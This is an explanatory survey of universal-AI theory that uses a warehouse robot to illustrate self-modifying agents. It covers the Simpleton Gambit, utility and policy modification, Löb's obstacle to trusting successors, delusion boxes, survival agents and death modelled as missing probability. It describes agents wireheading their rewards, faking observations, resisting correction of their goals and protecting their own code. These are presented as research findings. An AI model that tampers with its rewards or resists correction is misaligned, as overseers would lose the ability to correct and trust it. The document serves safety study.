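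The error grows with the length of the record. After 20 steps, the formula penalizes the honest environment by a factor of about a million for the agent's 20 identical actions, while the static program needs only one more bit to write the number 20 than the number 10. An agent with regular habits would therefore trust an honest record less and less as it got longer. The formula also does not use Orseau and Ring's own test for counterfeit memories.

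The mathematics doesn't require the action probabilities to be equal. Wyeth and Hutter assign action probabilities for a different purpose, to turn a model of an environment into a model of the whole history, and they note that any distribution over actions would work as well as the uniform one. They also discuss Self-AIXI, an agent with a prior over its own policy as well as over environments. Such a prior could favour simple policies. If "always output 1" had a weight of 1/32, the honest environment would be penalized by a factor of at most 32 for ten ones, instead of 1,024. This would avoid the regress too, because the prior over policies doesn't depend on the policy the agent is now computing. But a modification-aware agent couldn't improve this prior by observing its own actions, as an intact agent can, because it has no record of them that it can trust.

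Another option is to accept the circularity and look for a policy that passes Aumann, Hart and Perry's test when the agent's beliefs are derived from that same policy. The best policy always passes, but the worst one can too. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give an example in which a prisoner chooses her probability of cooperating with a twin who reasons much as she does. The best policy is to cooperate with probability 0.88 and the worst is to cooperate with probability 0.36, and both pass.

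### Whether planning in advance is enough

Policies' values calculated in advance distinguish the best policy from the worst, which the test does not. If an agent's code is intact and its utility depends only on what the environment writes to its memory, it can recompute the plan it would have made in advance, as Wei Dai recommends for the driver, and look up the action for $m$ without assigning $m$ a probability. The environments' prior weights and the policy's effects determine how much each possible origin of $m$ should count. With discount weights such as 1, 0.9 and 0.81, the value in advance also determines how much to discount a choice at step $t$, because that choice affects the total in proportion to $\gamma_t$.

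Tewolde and colleagues give another reason for AI agents to plan in advance. An agent that reasons from its present situation needs beliefs even for memory states that its policy never reaches, but the formula for those beliefs then divides zero by zero. Planning in advance avoids the division but leaves open what the agent does in those states. Halpern and Pass, in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, address this by requiring that a plan chosen before the game stay optimal even in situations the players do not expect to reach. A universal prior mostly closes the gap because, for every possible memory state, it includes environments that write that state at the first step whatever the agent does and then respond to the agent's next action. The agent's behaviour in every memory state therefore affects the value calculated in advance, though for complicated states the effect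 is so small that an approximate calculation might miss it.

The main drawback is the amount of computation required. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 61 finite problems with forgetful agents and tried to solve them. A commercial program that guarantees the best policy if it finishes did so only on tiny problems. Methods that improve a policy step by step could handle much larger problems, but they guarantee only a policy that passes the test. At each step, they weight the effect of an action by how often the agent would be in each situation where it could take that action. The search for a good plan therefore still uses the frequencies of memory states, but calculates them from the current policy instead of from coin tosses.

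Some agents' utility functions also depend on probabilities. A reward-seeking agent can read its reward from its memory state, but the knowledge-seeking agent's utility is a probability calculated from its history. A modification-aware agent doesn't have that history, so designers of a knowledge-seeking version would need something like $\rho^{*}(m)$ to define its utility.

Orseau and Ring say their formula may be the best hope for solving a problem that seems essential but may be intractable. They also suspect there may be "no perfect, canonical way to assign these probabilities", and think this could be the deepest result of their work. Physicists have a similar problem with Boltzmann brains, chance arrangements of matter that would have the same memories as a living person. *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument* (2024) argues that, without further assumptions, present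 data can neither confirm nor refute that one is such a brain.

*Algorithmic idealism* (2024) adds that a physical theory may predict how many of these brains exist, but treating that count as a probability is a separate assumption. It proposes asking only which state is likely to follow the present one, instead of which copy one is. A modification-aware agent could likewise predict its next memory state without first deciding which environment wrote the last one. This still doesn't produce a unique answer, because even the paper's simplest model uses an infinite collection of priors.

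## Agents that can change their own code

A modification-aware agent can rely on its program to recompute its plan, whatever its memory contains. A robot that can reach its own computer, or damage it by accident, might not be able to rely on its program either. Self-modification is a change to an agent's policy, utility function or code caused by the agent's own action. An agent that can modify itself has to choose its actions partly by which program will be running afterwards.

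### The Simpleton Gambit

Orseau and Ring studied agents that can change their own code in their 2011 paper on self-modification and mortality. The agent's program is stored in the environment, which can read the program but not change it. An infinitely fast device outside the environment runs the program. With each action, the agent also chooses the program that will run at the next step. It evaluates a candidate program by predicting the history the program would produce and scoring that history with the agent's current utility function.

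The test case is the Simpleton Gambit, in which the environment offers the agent more utility than it could get in any other way if it turns itself into a simpleton, an agent that performs the same default action forever. Because the environment can read the agent's program, the agent can't get this utility by temporarily imitating a simpleton while keeping its old program.

In the warehouse, a manager might inspect the robot's program every morning and give it a reward of 1 per trip if the whole program is "always turn left". Otherwise the robot receives an average of 0.6 per trip. Over 100 trips, the totals are 100 and 60, so the reward-seeking agent changes its program to "always turn left". It gives up the ability to choose because it values that ability only for the reward it brings.

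The goal-seeking agent is offered its goal in return for becoming a simpleton. If the simpleton would reach the goal after one step and the intact agent after three, the halving weights make these outcomes worth 0.5 and 0.125. The agent doesn't need its intelligence after reaching the goal, so it also accepts.

Even the knowledge-seeking agent can be induced to become a simpleton, although that seems a poor way to learn. The environment can promise revealing observations if the agent becomes a simpleton and endless repetition if it stays intact. The agent accepts if, for example, the promised observations would rule out 99% of the remaining prior weight and its own experiments would rule out only 90%. Its utility, $-\rho(h)$, depends on what the history rules out, not on whether any program can still use the knowledge.

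The prediction-seeking agent is a harder case. The environment can offer it easily predictable observations as a simpleton and complicated ones otherwise. An agent that already knew about the offer, but still had to learn to predict, would accept at once. An agent that has to discover the offer may not need it. Ring and Orseau put the number of errors a predictor makes in environment $q$ at about $-\log \rho(q)$, which is 100 if the prior weight of $q$ is $2^{-100}$. By the time the agent has learned enough to believe the offer, it may be predicting the complicated observations well too. Orseau and Ring leave this case open. (An agent whose only goal is to keep its original code would of course refuse.)

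By the agents' own standards, accepting is correct whenever the offer is real. The LessWrong wiki entry *Simpleton Gambit* adds the case of an agent that accepts because it wrongly believes it is facing the gambit. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to the manager's offer being real, and a simpleton without a deal earns nothing. Accepting is then worth 70 and refusing 60. In three cases out of ten, the robot turns left 100 times for no reward, and its new program can't detect or correct the mistake. Orseau and Ring call agents "mortal" if they can change their own code so that they no longer optimise their utility function, even though nothing has destroyed them.

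### Two models of self-modification

Orseau and Ring's environments put pressure on the agent to change its code. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked which agents would keep their code unchanged when they are not rewarded for changing it, even if they could install any program at any time.

In their model of policy modification, an action has two parts:

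$$a_t = (\check a_t,\ \pi_{t+1}).$$

The world action $\check a_t$ affects the environment, and $\pi_{t+1}$ is the policy that will choose the next action. An agent that chooses $\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t$ does not modify itself. The model covers both deliberate changes, such as a humanoid robot plugging itself into a terminal to patch its code, and accidents, such as a Mars rover driving into a rock and damaging its computer. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification. A program that uses Q-learning keeps revising its estimates, but the rule that maps a complete history to an action stays the same.

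The agent chooses a new policy by name, for example by writing out a program. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each history, and histories now include the policies the agent has chosen. There are always more such rules than histories, so some policies cannot have names.

In the second model, the agent chooses its next utility function, so that $a_t = (\check a_t, u_{t+1})$, and its next policy is whichever is best for $u_{t+1}$. This choice can produce any behaviour, because for any policy in the ordinary setting, one can define a utility function that gives 1 when the latest action agrees with that policy and 0 when it doesn't.

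Everitt and colleagues illustrate utility modification with a chess program that plays through a text interface. Its utility is its reward, which depends on making legal moves and winning. Because of a bug, the interface accepts moves such as "Knight F3" but also a command that sets the program's utility function to a constant 1. Whether the program should send that command depends on which utility function it uses to judge the result.

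### Three ways to value the same change

Everitt and colleagues compare three value functions. Let $h'$ be the history once the next observation has arrived, $\pi$ the policy under evaluation, and $\gamma$ the discount factor, 0.9 in the example below. The value of an action is

$$Q^{\text{he}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[u_{t+1}(h') + \gamma V^{\text{he},\pi}(h')\bigr]$$

for a hedonistic agent,

$$Q^{\text{ig}}_t = \mathbb{E}\bigl[u_{t}(h') + \gamma V^{\text{ig},\pi}_t(h')\bigr]$$

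for an ignorant agent, and

$$Q^{\text{re}}_t = \mathbb{E}\bigl[u_{t}(h') + \gamma V^{\text{re},\pi_{t+1}}_t(h')\bigr]$$

for a realistic agent. The hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. The other two use their present utility function, $u_t$, for the whole future. They differ in who they expect to be acting: the ignorant agent assumes that $\pi$ will go on choosing, while the realistic agent predicts the choices of $\pi_{t+1}$, the policy it has just installed.

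All three can differ on a single trip through the warehouse. The ordinary route earns the robot 0.9 on every trip. On the first trip only, it has two other options. It can take a shortcut over a magnetised floor plate, which earns 1 but overwrites its program with one that drives into the barrier forever. Or it can stop at a terminal, earn nothing on that trip, and set its utility function to a constant 1. Assume that a robot with a constant utility function stays parked.

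| First trip | Hedonistic value | Ignorant value | Realistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary route | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Shortcut over the plate | 9.1 | 9.1 | 1 |
| Stop at the terminal | 10 | 8.1 | 0 |

The ordinary route is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The ignorant robot values the shortcut at 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 because it assumes that its old program will control all later trips. It therefore takes the shortcut, but earns only 1 in total. The hedonistic robot stops at the terminal because its new utility function assigns 1 to every later moment, and it earns nothing under the original utility function. Only the realistic robot takes the ordinary route, and it earns 9.

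Each type of agent has its own theorem, and Theorem 14, for hedonistic agents, generalises the visit to the terminal. Installing a constant utility of 1 gives a hedonistic agent a value of $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest possible, so always installing it is an optimal policy. This also holds if the agent correctly predicts how the change will affect its later actions. Everitt and colleagues consider this the worst of the failures, because the changed agent might care only about surviving to enjoy its constant utility, and people might find it hard to stop the agent. They also allow for milder outcomes in which the agent doesn't mind being shut down.

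By Theorem 15, an ignorant agent is indifferent between two actions that have the same effect on the world but install different policies. If the shortcut took as long as the ordinary route, the ignorant robot would value both at 9 and might take either. It has no reason to seek damage to itself or to avoid it. Agents built on the dualistic picture, such as AIXI, are typically ignorant in this sense. The ignorance is in the value function, so an agent could have an accurate model of how the plate damages it and still calculate its values as if its old program would carry on.

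Theorem 16 covers a realistic agent whose initial policy $\pi_1$ is optimal. For every history $h$ that the agent actually reaches,

$$Q^{\text{re}}_1\bigl(h\,\pi_t(h)\bigr) = Q^{\text{re}}_1\bigl(h\,\pi_1(h)\bigr).$$

Any policy the agent has installed by time $t$ makes choices worth exactly as much, by the original standard, as those of the policy it started with. The proof is by induction. Suppose the current policy chooses optimally and the agent considers a successor that would act badly after one particular observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so this successor has a strictly lower expected value than the original policy, and the agent doesn't install it. The successor it does install therefore chooses optimally too, and the same argument applies at the next step.

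Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin, proved in 2012 that an optimal policy exists that never modifies itself. This result is weaker than it sounds because it also holds for ignorant agents. Theorem 16 applies to every optimal policy, regardless of how it breaks ties, but still allows harmless changes, such as a rewrite that makes the same choices faster.

### The whisky test

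A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Jan Leike and colleagues, including Everitt and Orseau, described a small experiment that showed the contrast between ignorant and realistic agents. The agent moves around a grid, loses 1 point per step and gets 50 for reaching the gold. Drinking a bottle of whisky on the way gives it 5 points but makes 90% of its moves random for the rest of the episode, so it usually takes far longer to reach the gold.

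The experimenters ran two versions of Rainbow, a deep reinforcement-learning program, with different learning rules. Q-learning calculates the value of a move as if the agent will take the best action at the next step. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if that action is random. The Q-learning version drank the whisky, and the Sarsa version learned to avoid it. The error in Q-learning is much the same as an ignorant agent's, because it calculates the value of drinking as if the agent would stay sober for the rest of the walk.

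The test was deliberately simple. The whisky changes only one number, the exploration rate, and the agent can drink it in many episodes and learn from the results. A robot that wipes its program would have no later episode in which to learn. The result is therefore better evidence for the distinction between the value functions than for Sarsa's safety on a real machine.

### When the safe result does not apply

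Everitt and colleagues conclude that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent's value function anticipates the effects of a change and judges them by the current utility function. Their proof also assumes, among other conditions, that the environment's responses don't depend on which modifications the agent has made. This is reasonable if nothing outside can inspect the agent's internals, but the Simpleton Gambit breaks the assumption because the warehouse manager reads the program and pays for the change. A realistic robot would therefore accept his offer, which with these discount weights is worth 10 against 6. The change is harmless if only the original utility function matters, but not to a designer who wanted the robot to remain able to respond to new situations.

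The original utility function may also be wrong, and a realistic agent resists having it corrected because a version with different goals would be worse at achieving its current ones. If the designers intended the utility function to change as the agent learned what people want, the agent has a reason to install a version that no longer learns. It can also have a reason to stop exploring. If trying unfamiliar aisles lowers the robot's expected reward from 0.9 to 0.85 per trip, it gains by deleting the code that explores. It may then never discover any errors in its model of the warehouse.

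The theorem also does not cover agents that misjudge what a change will do. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows exactly which actions modify it and how, and they call relaxing this assumption an important next step. If the realistic robot gives probability $p$ to damage from the magnetised plate, it values the shortcut at $9.1 - 8.1p$, which is more than 9 whenever $p$ is below about 1.2%. A robot that thinks the risk is 1% therefore takes the shortcut, and if the plate always does the damage, it loses 8 of the 9 it could have earned. If it had chosen the wrong aisle by mistake, it would have lost 0.9 and learned from the error.

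In the forum discussion *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, one commenter considers what would happen if engineers connected the output of AIXItl, the time-bounded version of AIXI, to its own source code. The commenter expects the agent to replace itself very quickly with something almost certainly useless, because it starts without a good model of self-modification. Every agent without detailed initial knowledge of its environment has this problem, the commenter adds. The argument is informal but fits the theorems. AIXItl starts planning when it knows very little about the effects of its actions, and it has no reason to leave its code alone while it learns.

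Planning errors matter more when their effects can be permanent. A robot might know what every action does but pick a wrong one on 1% of trips. If it misses one delivery with each slip, its discounted total falls from 9 to 8.91. If each slip instead installs a program that never delivers anything, the total falls to about 8.2. With a discount factor of 0.99, which gives the future much more weight, the same slips reduce the total by 1% when they only miss a delivery and by half when they replace the program. In the latter case, the chance that the original program is still running after 100 trips is only 37%.

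Theorem 16 rules out such mistakes by assuming that the agent starts out exactly optimal. Its proof relies on differences that no practical planner could detect. For example, a successor that would lose 5 units of utility after a one-in-a-million observation has an expected loss of 0.000005 units. An exact optimiser rejects that successor, but a planner with a small rounding error may install it. The successor may then evaluate its own replacement less accurately than the original agent would have, so errors can build up from one version to the next.

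Agents could reduce some of these errors by learning about themselves. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* adapts Hutter's equations to systems that learn models of their own calculations of future value. It also uses this framework to propose a way to stop agents from corrupting the source of their rewards. A self-modifying agent of this kind could learn from experience how well it plans, which is assumed in the realistic value function. But a model learned from past calculations is most reliable for changes like those the agent has already been through, and it depends on the change not having damaged the record of those calculations.

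### Demanding a proof first

A more cautious agent would refuse any rewrite it could not prove to be an improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, for example, can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the new code has higher expected utility. Under this rule, the robot that gave the plate a 1% chance of doing damage would stay off it, because a 99% chance that a change is harmless does not prove that the change is an improvement.

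The proof is only as good as the utility function it uses. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine would still tamper with its own inputs if this raised its reward. Theorem 16 has the same limit. A realistic chess program leaves its utility function alone but might alter the chessboard software to report wins.

In his interview with MIRI, Orseau called the Gödel machine a very nice design but said that Schmidhuber had not formalised it enough to establish whether and how it works, and that its search for proofs would take far too long. He compared it with Levin search, which solves a problem by running candidate programs until one produces the desired output. Levin search can test each candidate quickly, but a Gödel machine has to search for a proof about each one, which he thinks increases the running time very roughly from exponential to double-exponential. For a problem of size 10, that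 would be an increase from $2^{10}$, or 1,024, to $2^{1024}$, a number with 309 digits.

Proving that a rewrite is an improvement is even harder when the benefit will appear only at some unknown future time. Orseau suggests limiting proofs to simulations of the future up to a fixed horizon, which are easier to check and certain to finish. He notes that the result would begin to resemble an approximation of AIXI. It would also reintroduce a risk, because a rewrite could pass every simulated step and fail just after the horizon.

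### Why an agent cannot simply trust its successor

Even with unlimited time for proofs, the agent has a problem if its successor is as capable as it is. Researchers call agents "tiling" if each version can approve a next version that applies the same standard, like a repeating floor tile. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, study agents that approve a self-modification only if they find a proof about it.

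Say the robot reasons in a formal system $T$, a set of axioms and rules of inference. It wants to install a faster version that also reasons in $T$ and performs an action only after proving it safe. The robot can't work out in advance everything the new version will do, so it has to argue in general terms:

1. If the new version performs an action, then $T$ proves that the action is safe.
2. If $T$ proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
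3. So everything the new version does is safe.

The robot has to prove the second line within $T$. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, applies to any statement $\varphi$ in a system such as $T$. If $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$", then $T$ already proves $\varphi$. A robot that could prove the second line for every action could therefore prove every action safe, including driving off the edge of the loading dock.

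The robot could avoid the contradiction by approving a version that reasons in a slightly weaker system than its own, since a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But that version could in turn approve only a still weaker one. A robot that starts 100 levels up runs out of levels after 100 rewrites, even though each version may need to be better than the last. More generally, Fallenstein and Soares write that an agent that reasons too powerfully about itself becomes inconsistent and may make obviously bad changes, while one that reasons too weakly can't make even obviously good ones.

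An agent that trusts the proofs of its later versions too much may also never act, a problem known as the procrastination paradox. A robot must press a button but can do so at any time, and it waits whenever it can prove that a later version will press it. Tomorrow's version will either press the button or wait because it has proved that a still later version will. If today's robot trusts that proof, it concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed.

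The realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem only because the model gives them the correct value of every successor without specifying how they calculate it. A real program would have to judge an equally capable program using some limited form of reasoning. If it accepted good statistical evidence instead of a proof, it would avoid the logical obstacle but face the earlier problem of small risks that accumulate over many rewrites.

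### A standard that the change cannot reach

All of these safeguards evaluate the new program using some part of the agent from before the change. In Theorem 16, every later policy is evaluated with the original utility function and beliefs, and a Gödel machine's present code has to approve its next code. In *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, Perrier (2026) treats this dependence as a general feature of self-modification. He argues that a modification is always relative to something outside the operation, which he calls a supplement, and that the usual structure of self-reference collapses once the modification also extends to the supplement.

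Perrier works in an operator algebra, a system in which one can combine operations and in which their order may matter. He has one operator for updating the system, $\hat U$, one for telling states apart, and one for the system's representation of itself. He identifies the supplement with the operators $X$ that commute with the update:

$$\hat U X = X \hat U.$$

An operation that an update doesn't affect gives the same result whether it runs before or after the update. For example, an update might rewrite the warehouse robot's route planner but leave its distance counter alone. The robot can then make the same trip with the old and the new planner and compare the distances. If the update also rewrites the counter, a lower reading might mean that the route is shorter or that the counter is undercounting, and the robot would have no internal way to determine which.

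The algebra identifies what a designer would have to stop a system from changing, much as the test for altered memories needed a clock that the environment could not reset. The algebra doesn't give the probability that a real system would change its own standard, or how much harm would follow. The Gödel machine has no protected part, because it may rewrite any of its code, including the code that searches for proofs. Its old proof searcher would have to approve the new one, which again requires it to trust a successor as powerful as itself.

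## Agents whose code the environment can change, and their death

An agent can defeat its designers' purpose without changing its program or utility function, by changing what it observes. Ring and Orseau studied this possibility in 2011, then added a second, in which the environment rewrites the agent's program whether or not the agent would choose the change. They argue that a reward-seeking agent facing both will aim only to keep its program intact.

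### The delusion box

A delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent set its own observations. Ring and Orseau place it between the agent and the rest of the world, which they call the inner environment. In each cycle the agent sends an action $a^e_t$ to the inner environment and a program $d_t$ to the box. The inner environment replies with $o^e_t$, and the agent receives

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

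At first, the box passes everything through unchanged. In the warehouse, the box might be the software between the robot's reward sensor and its controller, once the robot has learned to reprogram that software.

The reward-seeking agent uses the box to set its reward to 1, the maximum, in every cycle. It doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step, and not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent therefore uses the box whenever $P$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, and may use it at lower values. For a robot that expects an average reward of 0.6 per trip, this threshold is about 0.71.

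The goal-seeking agent uses the box to fake the observations that count as reaching its goal. If one faked observation is enough and the real trip takes five steps, the box is the better choice once $P$ exceeds $2^{1-5}$, about 6%, because the weights halve at each step. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to produce a sequence it can predict perfectly. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing about the inner environment from the output of a program it wrote itself.

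The reward-seeking agent can overwrite its reward and leave the rest of each observation intact, so it can still see its surroundings. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite the observations themselves, which blinds them.

### An agent that only wants to survive

In the second part of the paper, the environment can write the agent's code as well as read it. Each reply from the environment includes $c_t$, the program that will choose the agent's next action. The agent can propose a program, but the environment decides which one to return. An infinitely fast device outside the environment still runs the program. Orseau and Ring dropped this assumption in their later work, where the environment computes the agent. The agent is realistic in Everitt and colleagues' terms, meaning that it predicts what each possible $c_t$ would do.

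Ring and Orseau introduce a survival agent, whose utility is 1 when its code $c_t$ is the same as its original program $c_0$, and 0 otherwise. Like the reward-seeking agent, it looks a fixed number of steps ahead. Ring and Orseau argue that in some environments it stops exploring, even though learning about its surroundings helps it avoid danger.

In their example, the agent has two actions. Action 1 leaves its program alone, while action 0 causes the environment to delete the program for one step and restore it on the next. Suppose the right aisle of the warehouse works this way, with a magnetised plate that wipes the robot's program and a maintenance system that reloads it. A robot looking 100 steps ahead expects a utility of 100 if it stays out and 99 if it enters once.

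Now suppose the robot assigns 1% probability to another hypothesis, in which the aisle is harmless and leads to a spare battery that would prevent the loss of its last 50 steps. Entering is worth 0.99 × 99 + 0.01 × 100 = 99.01, and staying out is worth 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 50 = 99.5. The robot therefore stays out, gets no new evidence about the aisle, and would never find out if someone removed the plate the next day.

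Exploring more can also endanger the agent. An asymptotically optimal agent is one whose performance eventually approaches the best possible in every environment it considers. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, shows that such an agent will eventually become incapacitated, or "essentially it will die". The thesis also describes an agent called Mentee, which explores by following a human mentor's policy and asks for advice less and less often. Mentee is not asymptotically optimal, but it did better in a small grid world with traps than asymptotically optimal agents did, because those agents often fell into the traps.

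### When a reward-seeker behaves like a survival agent

Suppose a reward-seeking agent has a delusion box, and the environment can replace its program with a simpleton, the program from the Simpleton Gambit that repeats one default action forever. While the original program runs, it sets the box to give a reward of 1. The simpleton sets the box to give 0. It follows that

$$r_t = 1 \iff c_{t-1} = c_0.$$

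The agent's total reward is therefore the number of steps chosen by its original program. A survival agent maximises the same number, so the two behave identically. (Ring and Orseau define the survival agent's utility with $c_t$ but use $c_{t-1}$ in this argument. The two versions can disagree about damage at the very end of the horizon, so the equivalence is exact only if both agents use $c_{t-1}$.)

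The argument needs several special conditions:

- The agent already knows its environment, including how to use the box.
- Only the original program and the simpleton can ever run.
- The simpleton always sets the reward to 0.
- The agent can overwrite its reward without losing any information about the world.
- Using the box costs nothing and brings no danger.

The third condition matters a great deal. If the simpleton left the box alone and the inner environment gave a reward of 0.9 per step, losing the original program would reduce the agent's reward by only 0.1 per step. The second condition matters just as much, since a very short program could also set the reward to 1 forever. A reward-seeking agent would accept such a replacement, but a survival agent would resist it. So the reward-seeking agent protects its own code only as one means of keeping its reward at 1.

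Without the fourth condition, the agent has to choose between watching for threats and using the box. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box for as long as it needs. A prediction-seeking agent is worse off because it risks prediction errors whenever it observes a complicated world.

Ring and Orseau expect an agent that has to learn its environment to behave like the optimal one in the limit, but do not prove it. Their argument about exploration gives a reason to doubt this, since a learner might stop exploring before it found the best way to protect itself. A weaker conclusion holds under more general conditions. If an agent can set its own reward and a replacement would probably set it lower, the agent has a reason to protect its program and no longer has a reason to make deliveries.

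The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its program, but only as a means to learning, because it would learn nothing by keeping its program intact in a predictable environment. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent may be the best basis for a general AI. It at least pursues what its designers specified, but a warehouse robot of this kind would have no reason to make deliveries either.

### Missing probability as death

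All these agents continue to receive observations after the environment overwrites their code. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) instead defines death as the end of the agent's interaction with the environment. An agent dies at time $t$ if it acts and receives no observation or reward in return. Its policy needs a new observation to choose another action, so the agent cannot act again.

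AIXI's semimeasures already contain a number that could stand for the chance of this. For an environment $\nu$, history $h$ and action $a$, the missing probability is

$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid ha),$$

where $e$ runs over all possible pairs of an observation and a reward. If turning right leads to the bay with probability 0.6 and to a barrier with probability 0.3, then on this reading the robot dies with probability 0.1.

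Death then has the same value as a state that gives zero reward forever. To prove this, Martin and colleagues add a special death observation with a reward of 0, which repeats at every later step once it has appeared. It receives all the missing probability, so the probabilities sum to one. Every term this adds to a policy's value is a probability multiplied by zero, so no policy's value changes. An agent can therefore take account of death without explicitly representing it, and its designers may have set death's value at 0 without noticing.

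### Subtracting 1 from every reward

Because death has an implicit value of 0, adding a constant to every reward can change whether an agent chooses to die. Suppose a robot can either continue for ten more steps at a reward of 0.5 each or die at once, ending the interaction. Continuing is worth 5 and death is worth 0, so it continues. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, the same ten steps are worth −5. Death is still worth 0 because no rewards follow it, so the robot now chooses to die.

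In standard reinforcement learning without early endings, this change would not affect behaviour, since every policy would lose the same amount. The same would be true here if death were an explicit state and the designers lowered its reward too. Ten steps of being dead would then be worth −10, and the robot would still choose the option worth −5. When missing probability represents death instead, subtracting $c$ from every reward lowers a policy's value by $c$ times the expected number of steps it survives (discounted if applicable), so policies that end sooner lose less.

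Martin and colleagues prove how an agent that knows its environment behaves in two extreme cases. If all rewards are non-negative and some action has a value above zero, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain death. If all rewards are negative and an action that leads to certain death is available, the agent always takes one.

The effect can appear before any reward turns negative. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a perilous one gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. With discount weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always choosing the safe action has a value of 1, and always choosing the perilous one has a value of 2/3. Subtracting 0.6 from each reward leaves both rewards positive but changes these values to 0.40 and 0.47,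 so the agent chooses the perilous action.

Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a safety device, because an agent that received them would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, rather than keep improving itself. They admit that a suicidal agent is dangerous too and that giving it a safe way to end itself would be hard. A delusion box would create another difficulty, because an agent whose rewards run from −1 to 0 could use the box to give itself 0 at every step, which has exactly the same value as death.

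### Why survivors come to believe they are safe

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to estimate its chance of dying, and Martin and colleagues prove that surviving lowers this estimate. A risky environment $\mu$ has a normalised version $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, which makes the same predictions in the same proportions but has no missing probability. When the agent survives a step at which $\mu$ assigned a 10% chance of death, $\mu$ assigned the resulting observation only 90% of the probability that $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ did, so the ratio of the agent's belief in $\mu$ to its belief in $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ falls by a tenth.

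For a robot that starts with equal belief in both, and faces this risk at every step, the figures are as follows.

| Steps survived | Probability of the risky environment | Estimated chance of dying at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 10.8% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% |

If the environment is risky, the true chance is 10% in every row. The only evidence for $\mu$ would be the robot's own death, which it can't learn from.

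The robot applies Bayes's rule correctly. If half of all warehouses were risky, about 99.5% of the robots still running after 50 steps would be in safe ones. But a robot in a risky warehouse reasons in exactly the same way. AIXI might take longer to reach this confidence, since its prior can favour the risky environment $\mu$. If the program for $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ is ten bits longer, $\mu$ starts out 1,024 times more probable, and $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ overtakes it after 66 steps at a 10% risk per step.

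Martin and colleagues also prove that AIXI's estimated chance of death along its own path goes to zero in the limit. This result has little relevance to a robot that faces a 10% risk of death at every step, because the robot has only a 0.5% chance of surviving the first 50 steps. The gradual fall shown in the table matters more in practice, because it begins as soon as the robot survives one risk.

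This kind of confidence applies only to the actions the agent takes. Suppose one action is always safe and another takes the robot over a cliff. The robot never takes the second action, and along the safe path the hypotheses that the cliff is fatal and that it is harmless make identical predictions. Its belief that the cliff is fatal therefore never weakens. AIXI can become sure that it will live forever without concluding that no action could kill it.

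### Other readings of the missing probability

These results about death matter for AIXI only if its missing probability tracks the danger to its hardware. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it does. In a forum post, *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth says he does not think anyone has sufficiently justified the death interpretation.

The probability goes missing because some programs stop writing symbols, which can happen for reasons unrelated to anvils or flat batteries. A program might stop after an uneventful trip, for example. No algorithm can pick these programs out in advance, so AIXI's prior has to include them. A different program might keep writing symbols after the robot is destroyed, describing the destruction as a black picture and a reward of zero at every later step. This program predicts the damage correctly without losing any probability.

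Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the gap as ignorance about what comes next. The semimeasure then represents a credal set, which is the set of all probability distributions that assign each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. If 0.1 is missing after a right turn, one distribution in the set assigns all of it to the bay, another assigns all of it to the barrier, and others divide it. To choose an action, the agent can use the Choquet integral, a form of expected value for incomplete probabilities. Here it equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set, so the agent plans for the worst case.

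A further option is normalisation, as in $\mu_{\text{norm}}$. The choice of reading can change what the agent does, as the perilous environment shows.

| Reading of the missing probability | Rewards 1 and 2: always safe | Rewards 1 and 2: always perilous | Rewards 0 and 1: always safe | Rewards 0 and 1: always perilous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Ignorance, worst case | 1 | 4/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
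| Normalisation | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

With the original rewards, the safe action is better only under the death reading. Under the ignorance reading, the interaction always continues, and even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 per step. Subtracting 1 from both rewards reverses the choice under the death reading but not under the other two, where it lowers every value by exactly 1.

After the subtraction, the first two readings agree. Wyeth and Hutter prove that they always agree when rewards are non-negative and include 0, because the worst possible future is then a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death. In this case, the usual equations for AIXI apply equally to a pessimist and to an agent that expects to die.

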